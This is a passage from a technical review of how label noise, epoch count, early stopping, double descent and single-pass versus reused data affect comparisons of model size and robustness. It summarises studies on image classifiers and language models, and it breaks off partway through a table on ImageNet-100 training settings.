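The table assumes that networks learn general patterns before they memorize wrong labels, and experiments with small transformers support this order. *Reason to Rote* trained a model to add four-digit numbers using 40,000 examples, 5% of which had wrong answers. By step 4,000, or about epoch 200, the model predicted the correct first digit for nearly all of the mislabeled sums, although it had never seen their correct answers. After about step 5,000, it began to predict the wrong answers instead. By the end of training, it had memorized almost all of them and still answered new sums almost perfectly. A second task, which required combining two facts about invented people, showed the same order less completely.

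Liu and Lu reported the reversed order in modular addition, where the answer is the remainder of a sum after division by 113. The gap between wrong and correct labels was larger at lower noise rates. They attribute the reversal to full-batch training, in which the same mislabeled examples contribute to every step, so their effect accumulates. They expect small batches to weaken or remove the reversal, because each step contains different mislabeled examples and a change that helps to memorize one group rarely helps with the next.

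The difficulty of the rule may matter as much as the batch size. Liu and Lu's networks reached 100% training accuracy quickly, but their test accuracy improved only much later, a delay known as grokking. Until a network finds the rule, it has to memorize correct labels one by one, just as it does wrong ones, so correct labels have no advantage. In the four-digit sums, the model found the rule early and could then answer most examples without memorizing them. *Reason to Rote* names grokking as a counterexample to the order it observed.

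Liu and Lu's evidence that the reversal extends to images is weak because chance can account for it. They trained a three-layer network on MNIST with full batches and 5% wrong labels. After one epoch, its predictions matched 10.87% of the wrong labels and 2.86% of the correct ones. Suppose it also gave the true class for 2.86% of the mislabeled images and one of the nine other classes for the rest. If the wrong labels were uniform over those nine classes, its predictions would match 97.14%/9 = 10.8% of them without any memorization. With 20% wrong labels, the same calculation gives 10.8%, and the measured figure was 10.75%. By the second epoch, the network matched 46% to 48% of the correct labels and about 6% of the wrong ones, again close to chance. In modular addition, the probability of matching a wrong label by chance is below 1%, so chance cannot explain the reversal there.

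The effect of training length on a size comparison depends on whether networks learn the rule or memorize the noisy labels first. If they learn the rule first, there is an early period when a network has learned the rule but not the noise. Faster networks go through this period sooner, so the choice of epoch can reverse the ranking. If networks memorize first, stopping early cannot separate the rule from the noise, and a short run may end before any size has generalized. Plotting accuracy separately on the correctly labeled and mislabeled training examples for each size shows which case applies.

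### When test error falls a second time

Longer training can still lower test error after memorization has begun, because some networks show double descent over epochs. Stephenson and Lee (2021), in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*, measured how this depends on width and noise. They trained ResNet-18s with base widths of 4, 32, 64 (the standard) and 92 channels on CIFAR-10 at noise rates from 0 to 10%, and averaged each result over ten random seeds.

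With clean labels, test error kept falling at every width. The two narrower networks showed little or no second descent at any noise rate. In the two wider ones, a small peak appeared at 2.5% noise, the critical level, though it was no larger than the ordinary fluctuations of test error during training. Above that level, the peak was pronounced. The second descent went below the first at noise rates of 2.5% to 5% for the standard network and 2.5% to 7.5% for the widest, and the last epoch had the lowest test error. At 10%, both networks had their lowest error during the first descent, so early stopping beat full training.

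These ranges show how a shared training length can favor one size. At 7.5% noise, stopping at the first minimum would have reduced the accuracy of the widest network but not the standard one, and training both to the end would have had the opposite effect. The experiment covers only one architecture and one dataset, and Stephenson and Lee lacked the resources to test networks much wider than 92 channels. Their theory predicts that the second descent disappears again in sufficiently large networks, but they did not observe this.

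Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, trace the second descent to parts of a model that learn at different speeds. They first analyzed linear regression with independent features and many more samples than features. After t steps of training, feature i adds approximately

Uᵢ(t) = σᵢ²θᵢ²(1 − ησᵢ²)^(2t) + (s²/n)(1 − (1 − ησᵢ²)^t)²

to the test error. Here σᵢ² is the variance of the feature, θᵢ its true coefficient, η the step size, s² the variance of the label noise and n the number of samples. The first term is the signal that the model has not yet learned, and it shrinks with training. The second is the noise that the model has absorbed, and it grows. Each feature's contribution therefore falls and then rises, at a speed set by ησᵢ².

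Two such curves with minima at different times can add up to a double descent. In one of Heckel and Yilmaz's examples, both features have the same signal, σᵢ²θᵢ² = 2.25, but their variances are 1 and 0.0225. With equal step sizes, the second feature's curve reaches its minimum about 46 times later than the first's. By then, the model has fit nearly all the noise it can through the first feature. A larger step size for the second feature brings the two minima together, which removes the second descent and lowers the best achievable error.

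Heckel and Yilmaz found a similar effect in deep networks trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels. In a five-layer convolutional network, the final layer learned faster than the others, and a smaller step size for that layer removed the double descent. In a ResNet-18, a smaller step size for the later half of the layers did the same. The error at the best stopping point also improved. The learning rates of individual layers can therefore determine whether a network recovers with longer training, even when its size and number of epochs stay the same. Heckel and Yilmaz did not vary width, so their results do not explain why Stephenson and Lee saw a second descent only in wide networks.

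Stephenson and Lee suggest a related cause: some image features are informative, slow to learn and little affected by the noise. To test this, they removed fine detail from the training images, keeping only the 100 directions in which the images varied most. The second descent disappeared, but test error rose because the lost detail had been useful.

Both studies conflict with the account based on effective model complexity (EMC), the number of samples a training procedure can fit. In that account, longer training produces double descent by raising EMC past the number of training samples. Stephenson and Lee give two reasons. First, they took networks at various points in training and replaced the final layer's weights with estimates of their final values, calculated from an approximate formula. The EMC of this procedure rose from below the number of training samples to above it, but test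 error showed no double descent. With noisy labels, test error was also lower than with ordinary training. Second, they observed no double descent below 2.5% noise, whereas they take the EMC hypothesis to predict it at every noise level.

Neither result strictly refutes Nakkiran and colleagues' hypothesis, because its wording allows for runs without a peak. But the results weaken EMC as an explanation, since two procedures can pass through the critical regime on the same data and only one of them has a peak. Knowing that a network is near interpolation is therefore not enough to predict whether more epochs will help.

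### Fast memorization and good final accuracy

A network that memorizes quickly can still end up as accurate as one that memorizes slowly. Liu and Lu's larger networks memorized sooner, but among the networks wide enough to fit every training label, the larger ones ended up at least as accurate as the smaller ones. A comparison during the first few hundred of the 200,000 epochs would have shown the larger networks fitting noise sooner, but not their later advantage.

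The width at which this advantage begins depends on weight decay. Stronger weight decay moved the interpolation threshold to larger widths, so after the same 200,000 epochs, a network that fitted all the noise under weak weight decay could leave some of it unfitted under strong weight decay. Accuracy continued to improve with width when the networks used the standard ReLU activation function, but it reached a ceiling with two alternatives, GELU and a quadratic function.

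Even after 200,000 epochs, the networks had not all reached the same stage. With AdamW and Muon, the late rise in test accuracy came sooner when weight decay was stronger. With plain stochastic gradient descent, only one of the settings tried led to noticeable generalization, and test accuracy was still rising at the end. Modular addition is also unusual in that one exact rule gives every correct answer, so the benefit of extremely long training may not carry over to photographs, where no such rule exists.

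### Separating training time from size

Pruning, the removal of weights from a trained network, confounds size with training time. *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization* (Jin, Carbin and colleagues, 2022) studies an algorithm that trains a network, removes the 20% of its remaining weights that are closest to zero, resets the learning rate to an early value and trains again. After ten rounds, about 11% of the weights remain, and the network has trained for nearly eleven times as long as the original. If it classifies new images better than the original, the cause could be the smaller size or the longer training.

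In tests with symmetric label noise, the best pruned network beat the original dense (unpruned) one in 11 of 13 combinations of network, dataset and noise rate, and matched it in the other two. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the gain was 5.2 points at 15% noise and 34.6 points at 60%. The pruned networks fitted correct labels much better than wrong ones. For the dense VGG-16, the average training loss was only 0.03 to 0.13 higher on mislabeled examples than on the rest, but after pruning the gap was 1.38 to 2.97.

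Jin and colleagues then changed one factor at a time. To isolate training time, they trained dense networks for the same number of steps and with the same learning-rate schedule as the pruned ones, without removing any weights. On clean data, the dense networks matched or beat the best pruned ones, so longer training could account for the whole benefit of pruning. With label noise, the dense networks did worse than the pruned ones on 9 of the 13 benchmarks. The gap for VGG-16 ranged from 3.6 to 34.2 points. On ImageNet, by contrast, the dense ResNet-50 had slightly lower test error than the pruned one.

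To isolate the effect of size, the researchers trained a series of narrower dense networks for the standard number of epochs. With noisy labels, the best of these came within 2.1 points of the best pruned network in every case, and on MNIST some did better. Having fewer weights was therefore enough to get most of the benefit under noise, without the extra training or pruning's choice of which weights to keep. This is fairly direct evidence that size can matter when the number of epochs is the same.

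These results do not show that smaller networks are more robust in general. The study compared the best of many reduced networks with a single full-size one, which gave the reduced networks more chances to do well. The full-size VGG-16 had also fitted its wrong labels almost as well as its correct ones, while the best reduced networks had not. The benefit may therefore come from being too small to fit the noise within the training time. The study tested no networks wider than the standard, so it could not show whether wider ones would have recovered. The dense networks' results also come from the end of training, and early stopping might have closed part of the gap.

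### How stopping rules favor one size

A stopping rule selects which checkpoint (a saved state of the network) represents each model size in a comparison. The simplest rule takes the last epoch. In the invented example, this rule favors the large network if training lasts 10 epochs, the small one if it lasts 30 or 90, and neither if it lasts 270. How much using the last epoch lowers test accuracy depends on the task. Baygorrea and Gomes's networks lost test accuracy as they memorized, while the transformers in *Reason to Rote* memorized nearly all the wrong answers and still solved new sums.

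Another common rule is to select the epoch with the highest accuracy on a validation set (labeled examples kept out of training). If the validation labels are clean, this rule avoids most of the damage from late memorization, so it most benefits the networks that would have lost the most accuracy. In the invented example, both sizes score 84%, and the difference in speed no longer affects the comparison.

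Experiments have to determine which model size gains more from selecting the best epoch. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, built a training set from 5,600 correctly labeled photographs of cats and dogs and 1,400 photographs of cars, each randomly labeled cat or dog. They trained networks with about 1, 10 and 100 parameters per image for 1,500 epochs. As the smaller or shallower networks fitted the cars' labels, they became worse at classifying new cats and dogs. The larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after fitting every random label, and hardly deteriorated afterwards. In this experiment, selecting the best epoch raises the scores of small networks and leaves those of large ones almost unchanged, so comparing them at the last epoch instead would widen the large networks' apparent advantage in robustness.

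Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also proved that fitting every label can be optimal in a simpler model. They analyzed kernel methods, which predict a label from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs. In their model, the similarity has a linear part of strength μ₁, which learns the general rule, and a remainder of strength μ⋆, which provides the capacity to fit individual labels. If a share ε of the labels is random, early stopping helps only when

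μ₁/μ⋆ > a/√(1 − a²), where a = (1 − ε)√(2/π).

The threshold is 0.83 when 20% of labels are random and 0.34 when 60% are. For kernels at or below the threshold, test error falls until the method has fitted every label. More random labels lower the threshold, so early stopping helps across a wider range of kernels. The theory does not explain how training would give a large, deep network a similar balance.

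The results for large networks appear to conflict with Stephenson and Lee's, whose wide ResNets did best with early stopping at 10% noise. In one variant, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová randomized the labels of 1,400 cats and dogs instead of adding cars. Half of those labels would be correct by chance, so about 10% of the training labels were wrong. The deeper networks with at least 10 parameters per image still had their lowest error after fitting all the labels, though for some the error then rose visibly. The number of parameters per image cannot explain the disagreement, because a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 has over 200. The two studies differ in the number of classes and training settings, among other things. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová also varied the learning rate with architecture and size, so their comparison did not isolate size either.

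Many teams lack the resources to train to the end and then pick the best epoch. Instead, they stop when validation accuracy has not improved for a set number of epochs, known as the patience. Stephenson and Lee point out that this rule usually captures only the first descent. In their experiment, it would have given the widest network a suboptimal result at noise rates of 2.5% to 7.5%, while the narrow networks had no second descent to miss. A short patience can therefore make large networks look less robust than they would be after full training.

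The interval between evaluations also matters. If a team evaluates the invented networks only every 30 epochs, it records the small network's best accuracy of 84% but misses the large network's peak at epoch 10 and records a best of only 76%. Evaluating at equal intervals of training loss instead of epochs would make the comparison fairer. Selecting the best epoch on the test set adds a further bias, because a network whose test accuracy fluctuates more is more likely to score high by chance.

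Validation labels often contain errors too, since teams usually set aside part of the same noisy dataset for validation. As with noisy test labels, symmetric errors that are independent of the network's own mistakes preserve the expected ranking of epochs but shrink the differences between them. With ten classes and 20% noise, a 1-point difference in true error becomes 0.78 points, and estimating a true error of 16% with the same precision takes about 2.7 times as many noisy labels as clean ones. The choice of epoch therefore becomes more random, which lowers accuracy most for a network whose accuracy peaks only briefly, as a fast-learning large network's may.

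Systematic errors are more harmful because they can shift the chosen epoch in one direction. If annotators often label blurred dogs as cats, a network that has learned this error scores higher on validation images with the same mislabeling, but lower when measured against the true classes. The rule then favors later epochs and whichever model size learns the error more thoroughly, as NASNet-large did in Northcutt and colleagues' results. Correcting the validation labels by hand removes this bias and takes far less work than correcting the whole training set.

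## Single-pass training

When training stops matters less if a network never trains on a label twice. In single-pass training, every update uses new examples, and training usually ends when the data or the computing budget runs out. Language models commonly learn from web text this way. Most of the image experiments described so far instead reused the same labels for tens to thousands of epochs.

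In single-pass training, the network has not yet trained on the examples in a batch before the update, so its average loss on them is an unbiased estimate of its loss on new data with the same noise. The formula for measured error under noisy test labels therefore also applies to the training error of a single-pass run. With ten classes and 20% symmetric noise, a network with a true error of 10% disagrees on average with 27.8% of the labels in each new batch, and a perfect network disagrees with 20%. When data is reused, the training loss is no longer an unbiased estimate, because it also falls as the network memorizes individual labels.

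A wrong label can still push its own update in the wrong direction, but all later updates come from other examples. Unless the network can memorize a label from one exposure, it stays far from interpolating the training data, and so usually far from the critical regime.

### How symmetric noise changes the gradient

Let πₖ be the probability that an input belongs to class k. Symmetric noise at rate p, with C classes, changes the probability of label k to

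qₖ = (1 − p)πₖ + (1 − πₖ)p/(C − 1) = λπₖ + (1 − λ)/C, where λ = 1 − pC/(C − 1).

If p is below (C − 1)/C, λ is positive, so the most probable class remains the most probable label. With ten classes, this holds for noise rates below 90%. At 40% noise, a clear photograph of a dog has a 60% chance of the label "dog" and a 4.4% chance of each other label. At 80% noise, the chances are 20% and 8.9%, so "dog" is still the most probable label.

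The gradient changes in the same way. Under cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, the average gradient with respect to the network's output scores is s − q, where s contains the predicted probabilities. Substituting for q gives

s − q = λ(s − π) + (1 − λ)(s − 1/C).

The first term is the gradient from correct labels, multiplied by λ. The second pulls the network towards giving every class the same probability. With ten classes and 40% noise, λ is 0.56, so the average update combines 56% of the clean gradient with a 44% pull towards uniform predictions. Symmetric noise therefore weakens the training signal and makes predictions less confident, but the best possible predictor still ranks the true class first. Updates from individual batches vary around this average, especially when the batches are small.

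More data does not necessarily correct systematic label errors. If annotators label 60% of deer as horses, "horse" is the most probable label for a deer, so more data makes the network more confident in the wrong answer.

### How much data the noise costs

A weaker signal means that a network needs more labels to learn the same thing. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, express this cost as an effective sample size. For two classes whose labels flip with probability η < 1/2, D noisy labels are worth about

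D(1 − 2η)²

correct ones. The derivation assumes a corrected loss. If ℓ(a) is the ordinary loss on the label in the dataset and ℓ(b) is the loss on the other label, the corrected loss is

[(1 − η)ℓ(a) − ηℓ(b)]/(1 − 2η).

The corrected loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the ordinary loss on the correct label. In an invented example with a flip rate of η = 0.2, a network has a loss of 0.1 on the correct label and 2.3 on the wrong one. The corrected loss is −0.63 when the dataset contains the correct label and 3.03 when it contains the wrong one. The average is 0.8 × (−0.63) + 0.2 × 3.03, or about 0.1.

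The correction removes the bias, but dividing by 1 − 2η increases the variance in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)². Averaging over D examples divides the variance by D, so an average over D noisy labels is about as precise as an average over D(1 − 2η)² correct labels.

| Flip rate η | Share of the data that remains effective | Worth of 1 million noisy labels | Labels needed to compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
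| 0.2 | 0.6² = 36% | 360,000 | 2.8 times as many |
| 0.4 | 0.2² = 4% | 40,000 | 25 times as many |

If 20% or 40% of the labels are wrong and the experimenter could find and discard them, 80% or 60% of the data would remain. An undetected wrong label thus does much more harm than a missing one.

These figures give only a rough sense of scale, because most training uses the ordinary loss and the correction requires a known flip rate. The flips also add variance equal to η(1 − η)(ℓ(a) − ℓ(b))²/(1 − 2η)², which grows with the gap between the two losses.

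Model size does not appear in the formula, which makes it a useful baseline for comparing sizes. Subramanyam and colleagues start from a common scaling law, in which a model with N parameters has the loss

A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where A, B, E, α and β are constants fitted to experiments. If label noise only reduces the effective value of D, it raises the second term by the same amount at every size. A larger or smaller increase for big models, at equal D, would then be evidence that size itself affects robustness. Subramanyam and colleagues used one model size per task, so their experiments cannot test this prediction.

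### Fresh data against reused data

When each training example is used only once, a size comparison measures how well each network learns from noisy gradients. With repeated passes, it also measures how much each network memorizes wrong labels and how much that memorization harms it. A larger network could learn better from noisy gradients but be harmed more by memorization, so a ranking from one setting shouldn't be applied to the other without separate evidence.

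Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, compared the two settings directly. They trained each network twice with the same code, once on a fixed set of images and once on new images at every step. After equal numbers of steps,

test error with reused data = test error with fresh data + bootstrap error.

The bootstrap error is the difference in test error between a run that reuses its training images and a run that sees each image once. CIFAR-10 is too small for the single-pass run, so the researchers generated 6 million similar images and labeled them with a classifier that was 98.5% accurate. One run made 100 passes over 50,000 images, and the other made a single pass over 5 million. Both stopped early if the training error on the reused images fell to 1%. Among 500 randomly chosen convolutional networks with 70,000 to 5.5 million parameters, the test errors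 of the two runs were often within 3% of each other. Networks that learned quickly from fresh data also tended to generalize well from reused data.

A single-pass comparison may not predict the outcome of a repeated-data comparison when labels are wrong. Nakkiran and colleagues did not add label noise in their main experiments, but they explain why the two settings should diverge when labels are uncertain. As data and model size grow, a network trained on fresh data converges to predicting the most probable class, whereas a network that interpolates reused data behaves as if it sampled its prediction from the label distribution. With 20% symmetric training noise, unambiguous images and correct test labels, the first network would make no errors and the second would be wrong 20% of the time.

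The main measure in these experiments does not show that difference. It is soft error, which is one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct class. In the same example, the fresh-data network gives the correct class a probability of 80%, so its soft error is 20%. The interpolating network is fully confident and right 80% of the time, so its average soft error is also 20%. The researchers chose soft error partly because they wanted a measure on which the gap vanishes at large scale. A study of label noise should also report ordinary error, because it shows how often a user gets a wrong answer.

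The gap was also larger with few samples and without data augmentation, and according to the paper it can be large when test error rises during training, as in double descent over epochs. Stephenson and Lee saw a clear second descent only in their wider ResNets, so the gap between fresh and reused data may depend on model size when labels are noisy. If it does, the ranking of models after a single pass would be a poor guide to their ranking after many epochs.

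### Repetition and model size

Experiments on text show that the effect of model size on memorization can depend strongly on repetition. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, trained language models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The training text included groups of 500 book excerpts, and each excerpt appeared between 1 and 128 times, depending on its group. After training, the researchers gave each model the first 50 tokens of an excerpt and checked whether it reproduced the next part word for word.

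None of the models reproduced the next 50 tokens of any excerpt that had appeared fewer than eight times. At eight appearances, only the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded, for two excerpts. At 128 appearances, it reproduced 8,000 tokens exactly for 248 of the 500 excerpts, while the 3-billion-parameter model did so for three and the smallest model for none. On this measure, the model sizes would not differ on text that appeared once but would differ greatly on text that appeared 128 times.

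The threshold of eight exposures may not apply to wrong labels. A class label contains far less information than 50 tokens of text, so a network might memorize it after fewer exposures. A model can also fail a test of exact recall even though it has partly memorized the text.

The experiment also shows that a model can train on the same example many times in a single pass over a dataset. Xu and colleagues made one pass over their training text, which contained some excerpts 128 times. An image dataset collected from the web can likewise contain many copies of a photograph with the same wrong caption. A single-pass experiment therefore needs to remove duplicates, or at least count them.

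### Fixed and redrawn noise

Repeated passes let a network memorize wrong labels only if those labels stay the same. With fixed noise, the experimenter corrupts the labels once, before training, so every epoch uses the same wrong labels. With redrawn noise, the program draws a new random label each time it loads an example.

Suppose a network trains for 200 epochs on ten classes, with 40% label noise redrawn each epoch. An image of a dog appears with the label "dog" about 120 times and with each other label about nine times. If the network memorizes the most frequent label of each image, it therefore memorizes the correct one. The labels behave much as they do in a single pass, but the images repeat, so the network can still overfit to them.

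Two studies with the same architecture, noise rate and number of epochs could reach opposite conclusions about model size if one fixes the label noise and the other redraws it each time an example is loaded. A large network's extra capacity lets it memorize wrong labels when the noise is fixed, but can help it average them out when the noise is redrawn. The two methods can differ by a single line of code, which adds noise either when the program builds the dataset or when it loads an example, so researchers need to report which one they used.

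If it is unclear whether a paper used fixed or redrawn label noise, the training accuracy may show which. Under 40% redrawn symmetric noise, no network can match more than 60% of the labels on average, so a training accuracy of 95% on the noisy labels means that the noise was fixed. An accuracy below 60% is consistent with either, because the network may not have memorized the fixed labels yet. Real datasets usually store one label per example, so their errors are fixed, and experiments with redrawn noise are a poor model of repeated training on them.

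### Noisy text at one model size

Studies of noise in pretraining, the initial training of a language model on a large body of text, usually corrupt the text itself. Each token is both the label for one prediction and an input to later ones, so a random token corrupts both labels and inputs. A network can also learn to recognize a run of random tokens as noise, but a plausible wrong label is much harder to recognize.

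In their language experiments, Subramanyam and colleagues trained a small model for a single pass over web text. They corrupted up to half the sequences by replacing half the tokens in each with random ones. Corrupting half the sequences raised the test loss, averaged over three runs, by 0.30 with 100 million training tokens, 0.13 with 1 billion and 0.09 with 10 billion. The same noise rate therefore does less harm in a longer run, even when the model is the same size.

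They fitted these results with a data term of B/(D^β Q^γ), where Q is the share of intact sequences, and found that β and γ were both about 0.40. They interpret a γ below 1 to mean that effective data shrinks more slowly than quality. In their derivation, however, the power β applies to the whole effective sample size, so effective data scales as Q^(γ/β), or roughly in proportion to Q. Corrupting half of the sequences then has about the same effect as removing them. Under the rule for flipped labels, by contrast, flipping 20% of the labels leaves only 36% of the data effective. Robustness to random text is therefore weak evidence of robustness to wrong labels.

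Longer single-pass runs need more text, which may come from worse sources. Yang (2025), in *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law*, studied datasets that become noisier as they grow. In his theory, the error from noise is proportional to the noise variance divided by the number of samples, so if the variance grows as fast as the dataset, more data brings no improvement. He tested this on a 410-million-parameter model by replacing tokens with random ones. The validation loss rose from 3.92 with 4 million tokens, 5% of them corrupted, to 4.02 with 16 million tokens, 20% of them corrupted. On clean text, the loss fell from 2.81 to 2.69 over the same range of dataset sizes.

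A team that gives its larger model more text could run into the same problem and mistake the effect of the extra noise for an effect of model size. Yang's experiments do not show whether larger models tolerate such noise better, because he varied the noise at only one size per model family. His models had also already completed pretraining, and the clean runs made two to six passes over the new text, so this was not single-pass pretraining. The gap of 1.1 at 5% corruption is surprisingly large compared with the 0.30 that Subramanyam and colleagues found with a quarter of all tokens corrupted, so something other than the noise may have contributed.

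### Noisy pretraining at two model sizes

In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models with 160 million and 1 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. They replaced a share of the sequences entirely with random tokens and measured the loss on clean text. They were mainly testing a short preliminary stage of training on artificial sequences, which lowered the final loss at both sizes. Comparing the baseline models, which skipped this stage, does not isolate the effect of size under noise, because several other settings changed along with size.

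| Setting | 160 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Update steps | 10,000 | 25,000 |
| Training tokens | 0.66 billion | 1.64 billion |
| Peak learning rate | 0.0007 | 0.0005 |
| Noise rates | 0, 10, 30 and 50% | 0, 5, 10 and 15% |

Even the longer run used only about 1% of C4, judging by the size that Subramanyam and colleagues report, so neither model needed to reuse text. But the difference in training length confounds the comparison. Guo and colleagues also trained the smaller model for 20,000 steps. At 50% noise, its increase in loss over the clean control fell from 0.191 after 10,000 steps to 0.150 after 20,000. At 10% noise, the increase fell from 0.032 to 0.023.

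Doubling the training length thus removed about a fifth of the damage at 50% noise, with model size unchanged. If the trend continued, 25,000 steps would remove about 27%. A model with 1 billion parameters could therefore look about a quarter more robust than the smaller one just because it trained longer.

The researchers also measured perplexity on LAMBADA, a benchmark in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. Perplexity is lower when the model gives the correct word a higher probability. The larger model's perplexity rose from 114 in its clean control to 142 at 10% noise, while the smaller model's stayed at 405. The smaller model therefore seems more robust on this test, although the larger model performed far better at both noise rates. However, the smaller model's scores had standard deviations of over 40 across three runs, so a moderate loss could have gone undetected. The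 difference in training length also affects this comparison.

To isolate the effect of size, an experimenter would train both models on the same sequence of tokens at the same noise rates, with a clean control for each. Because the damage shrinks during training, the comparison should cover several training lengths. If the learning rate declines on a schedule, as it did here, each length requires a separate run. The learning rate is still high halfway through a long run, so a checkpoint from that point is not equivalent to a finished run of half the length.

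## Dataset size and the number of wrong labels

Two models trained on the same examples at the same noise rate are given the same number of wrong labels, but a larger dataset contains more wrong labels at that rate. A noise rate of 20% means 10,000 wrong labels in CIFAR-10 and about 256,000 in ImageNet, and a network that can memorize 10,000 labels may be far too small to memorize 256,000. The noise rate also doesn't specify the number of correct labels, the total number of examples or the number of parameters per example. Experimenters often change several of these at once when they raise the noise rate.

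### Adding wrong labels or replacing correct ones

Researchers can reach a given noise rate either by replacing correct labels with wrong ones or by adding wrongly labeled examples to a clean set. In an invented example, a network with 1 million parameters trains for 100 epochs in batches of 128.

| Training set (invented example) | Correct labels | Wrong labels | Total examples | Parameters per example | Updates |
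|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50,000 | 0 | 50,000 | 20 | 39,100 |
| Half of the labels replaced | 25,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 | 20 | 39,100 |
| Wrong labels added | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 78,200 |

Both noisy sets have a noise rate of 50%. Replacing correct labels with wrong ones halves the number of correct labels, so any drop in accuracy reflects both the harm from wrong labels and the loss of correct ones. Adding wrong labels keeps all the correct ones but doubles the number of updates, and the extra training can hide part of the harm. Halving the epochs would restore the original number of updates, but the network would then see each correct label 50 times instead of 100. Doubling the batch size would keep both numbers constant, but batch size affects robustness too.

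Replacing correct labels with wrong ones imitates careless annotation of a fixed set of images. Adding mislabeled examples is closer to the situation of a team that could extend a small clean dataset with poorly labeled images from the web. Adding examples also brings every model closer to the limit of what it can fit, and the smallest model reaches that limit first.

### Massive noise with enough correct labels

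The best-known early evidence of robustness comes from adding randomly labeled examples to a fixed set of correctly labeled images. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added up to 100 random examples per correct one on MNIST, 10 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet. Random labels are sometimes right, so 89% of the labels in the noisiest MNIST set were wrong, just below the 90% expected from pure guessing. A four-layer convolutional network trained on that set still classified 91% of the test images correctly. On CIFAR-10, with 82% wrong labels, a 101-layer ResNet reached 85% accuracy. On ImageNet, an 18-layer ResNet had the right class among its top five predictions for 70% of the images.

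Two differences between the experiments may explain why these results seem to contradict those of Li and colleagues, whose ResNet-18 fell to 27% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a nominal noise rate of 80%. First, that noise rate leaves at most about 14,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 labels correct, whereas Rolnick and colleagues kept every correct label. Second, Li and colleagues trained until the network had fitted nearly all its labels. No network could do that in Rolnick and colleagues' 2017 experiments, because each CIFAR-10 image appeared up to 11 times, mostly with conflicting labels.

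Reusing images probably mattered less than the number of correct labels. In a test with 2,500 correctly labeled MNIST images, Rolnick and colleagues drew the noisy examples either from the same images or from the rest of the dataset, and the results were essentially identical. But MNIST has only 60,000 training images, so this test could cover at most 23 noisy examples per correct one.

The number of correct labels needed grew with the noise. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, a convolutional network needed about 2,000 correct labels when each came with 10 noisy ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. The rule for effective sample size from single-pass training predicts nearly this pattern. With α noisy labels per correct one, the signal in the average gradient shrinks to λ = 1/(1 + α). If the value of the data shrinks by λ², as in the two-class case, then n correct labels in a dataset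 of n(1 + α) examples are worth

n(1 + α)/(1 + α)² = n/(1 + α)

clean examples. That gives 2,000/11 ≈ 182 and 10,000/51 ≈ 196, almost the same number. The rule is only approximate, so the agreement may be partly luck. Still, the required number of correct labels rises roughly in proportion to the noise ratio, and the total dataset grows much faster, here from 22,000 to 510,000 examples.

Rolnick and colleagues also concluded that larger architectures tend to be more robust. On MNIST, they compared a perceptron (a network with no hidden layers), fully connected networks with one, two and four hidden layers, and the convolutional network. The perceptron's accuracy fell fastest, to 40% at the highest noise ratio. On CIFAR-10, the 101-layer ResNet lost accuracy more slowly than convolutional networks with four and six layers. These networks differ in design and depth as well as parameter count,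 so the ranking is weak evidence about size. The description of the experiments also omits the number of epochs. If every run had the same number, a network trained on the noisiest MNIST set made 101 times as many updates as one trained on the clean set.

Batch size and learning rate also contributed to the robustness. At the highest MNIST ratio, a batch of 128 contains on average only 1.3 of the examples with guaranteed correct labels, so the batch has to be large enough for the random labels to cancel out. A two-layer convolutional network became more robust when Rolnick and colleagues raised the batch size from 32 to 256. They also simulated an infinitely large batch by training on the average loss over all possible noisy labels, and accuracy did not fall as the noise increased. In the main experiments, they tried four learning rates at each noise level and reported the best result. Higher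 noise generally called for a lower rate, so a fixed learning rate would have made the same networks appear less robust.

The same number of wrong labels can also do different amounts of harm, depending on the images they are attached to. Adding CIFAR-100 images with random CIFAR-10 labels reduced accuracy only about half as much as adding mislabeled CIFAR-10 images. Adding randomly labeled images of pure static did not noticeably reduce accuracy.

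### Larger image datasets and longer training

Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, added wrong labels by training for longer instead of adding images. To get r wrong labels per correct one, they corrupted each label with probability r/(1 + r) and trained 1 + r times as long. At r = 1, half the labels are wrong and training takes twice as long, so the network should see each correct label as often as in the clean run.

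They trained ViT-Base, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on subsets of 10 and 100 classes. For the full dataset, they also ran a fixed-budget version in which training did not get longer.

| Dataset and budget | Test accuracy, clean labels | Test accuracy, 50% wrong labels | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | 62.3% | 50.8% | −11.5 |
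| ImageNet-100 | 64.5% | 45.9% | −18.6 |
| ImageNet-1000, training extended | 73.8% | 74.8% | +1.0 |
| ImageNet-1000, fixed budget | 73.8% | 71.1% | −2.7 |

Peng and Jin attribute the rise on ImageNet-1000 to the extra training, and the fixed-budget result supports this. At the same noise rate, doubling the training added 3.7 points, more than the 2.7 points lost to noise at a fixed budget. The clean network trained for 300 epochs and the noisy one for 600, so the clean network might also have improved with 600 epochs.

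They attribute the contrast between the datasets to the amount of correct information, since the full dataset has 1.28 million images. Their training settings suggest another reason. Training on the subsets was unstable at high noise, so they enlarged the batches and reduced the number of epochs in proportion. Reducing the number of updates in proportion would have kept the number of examples processed constant, but reducing the number of epochs lowers it, because an epoch covers the whole dataset at any batch size. If the listed epochs are full passes through the dataset, the ImageNet-100 runs differed as follows.

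| Wrong labels | Epochs | Batch size per processor | Times each image appears with its correct label | Updates relative to the clean run | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 128 | 300 | 1 | 64.5% |
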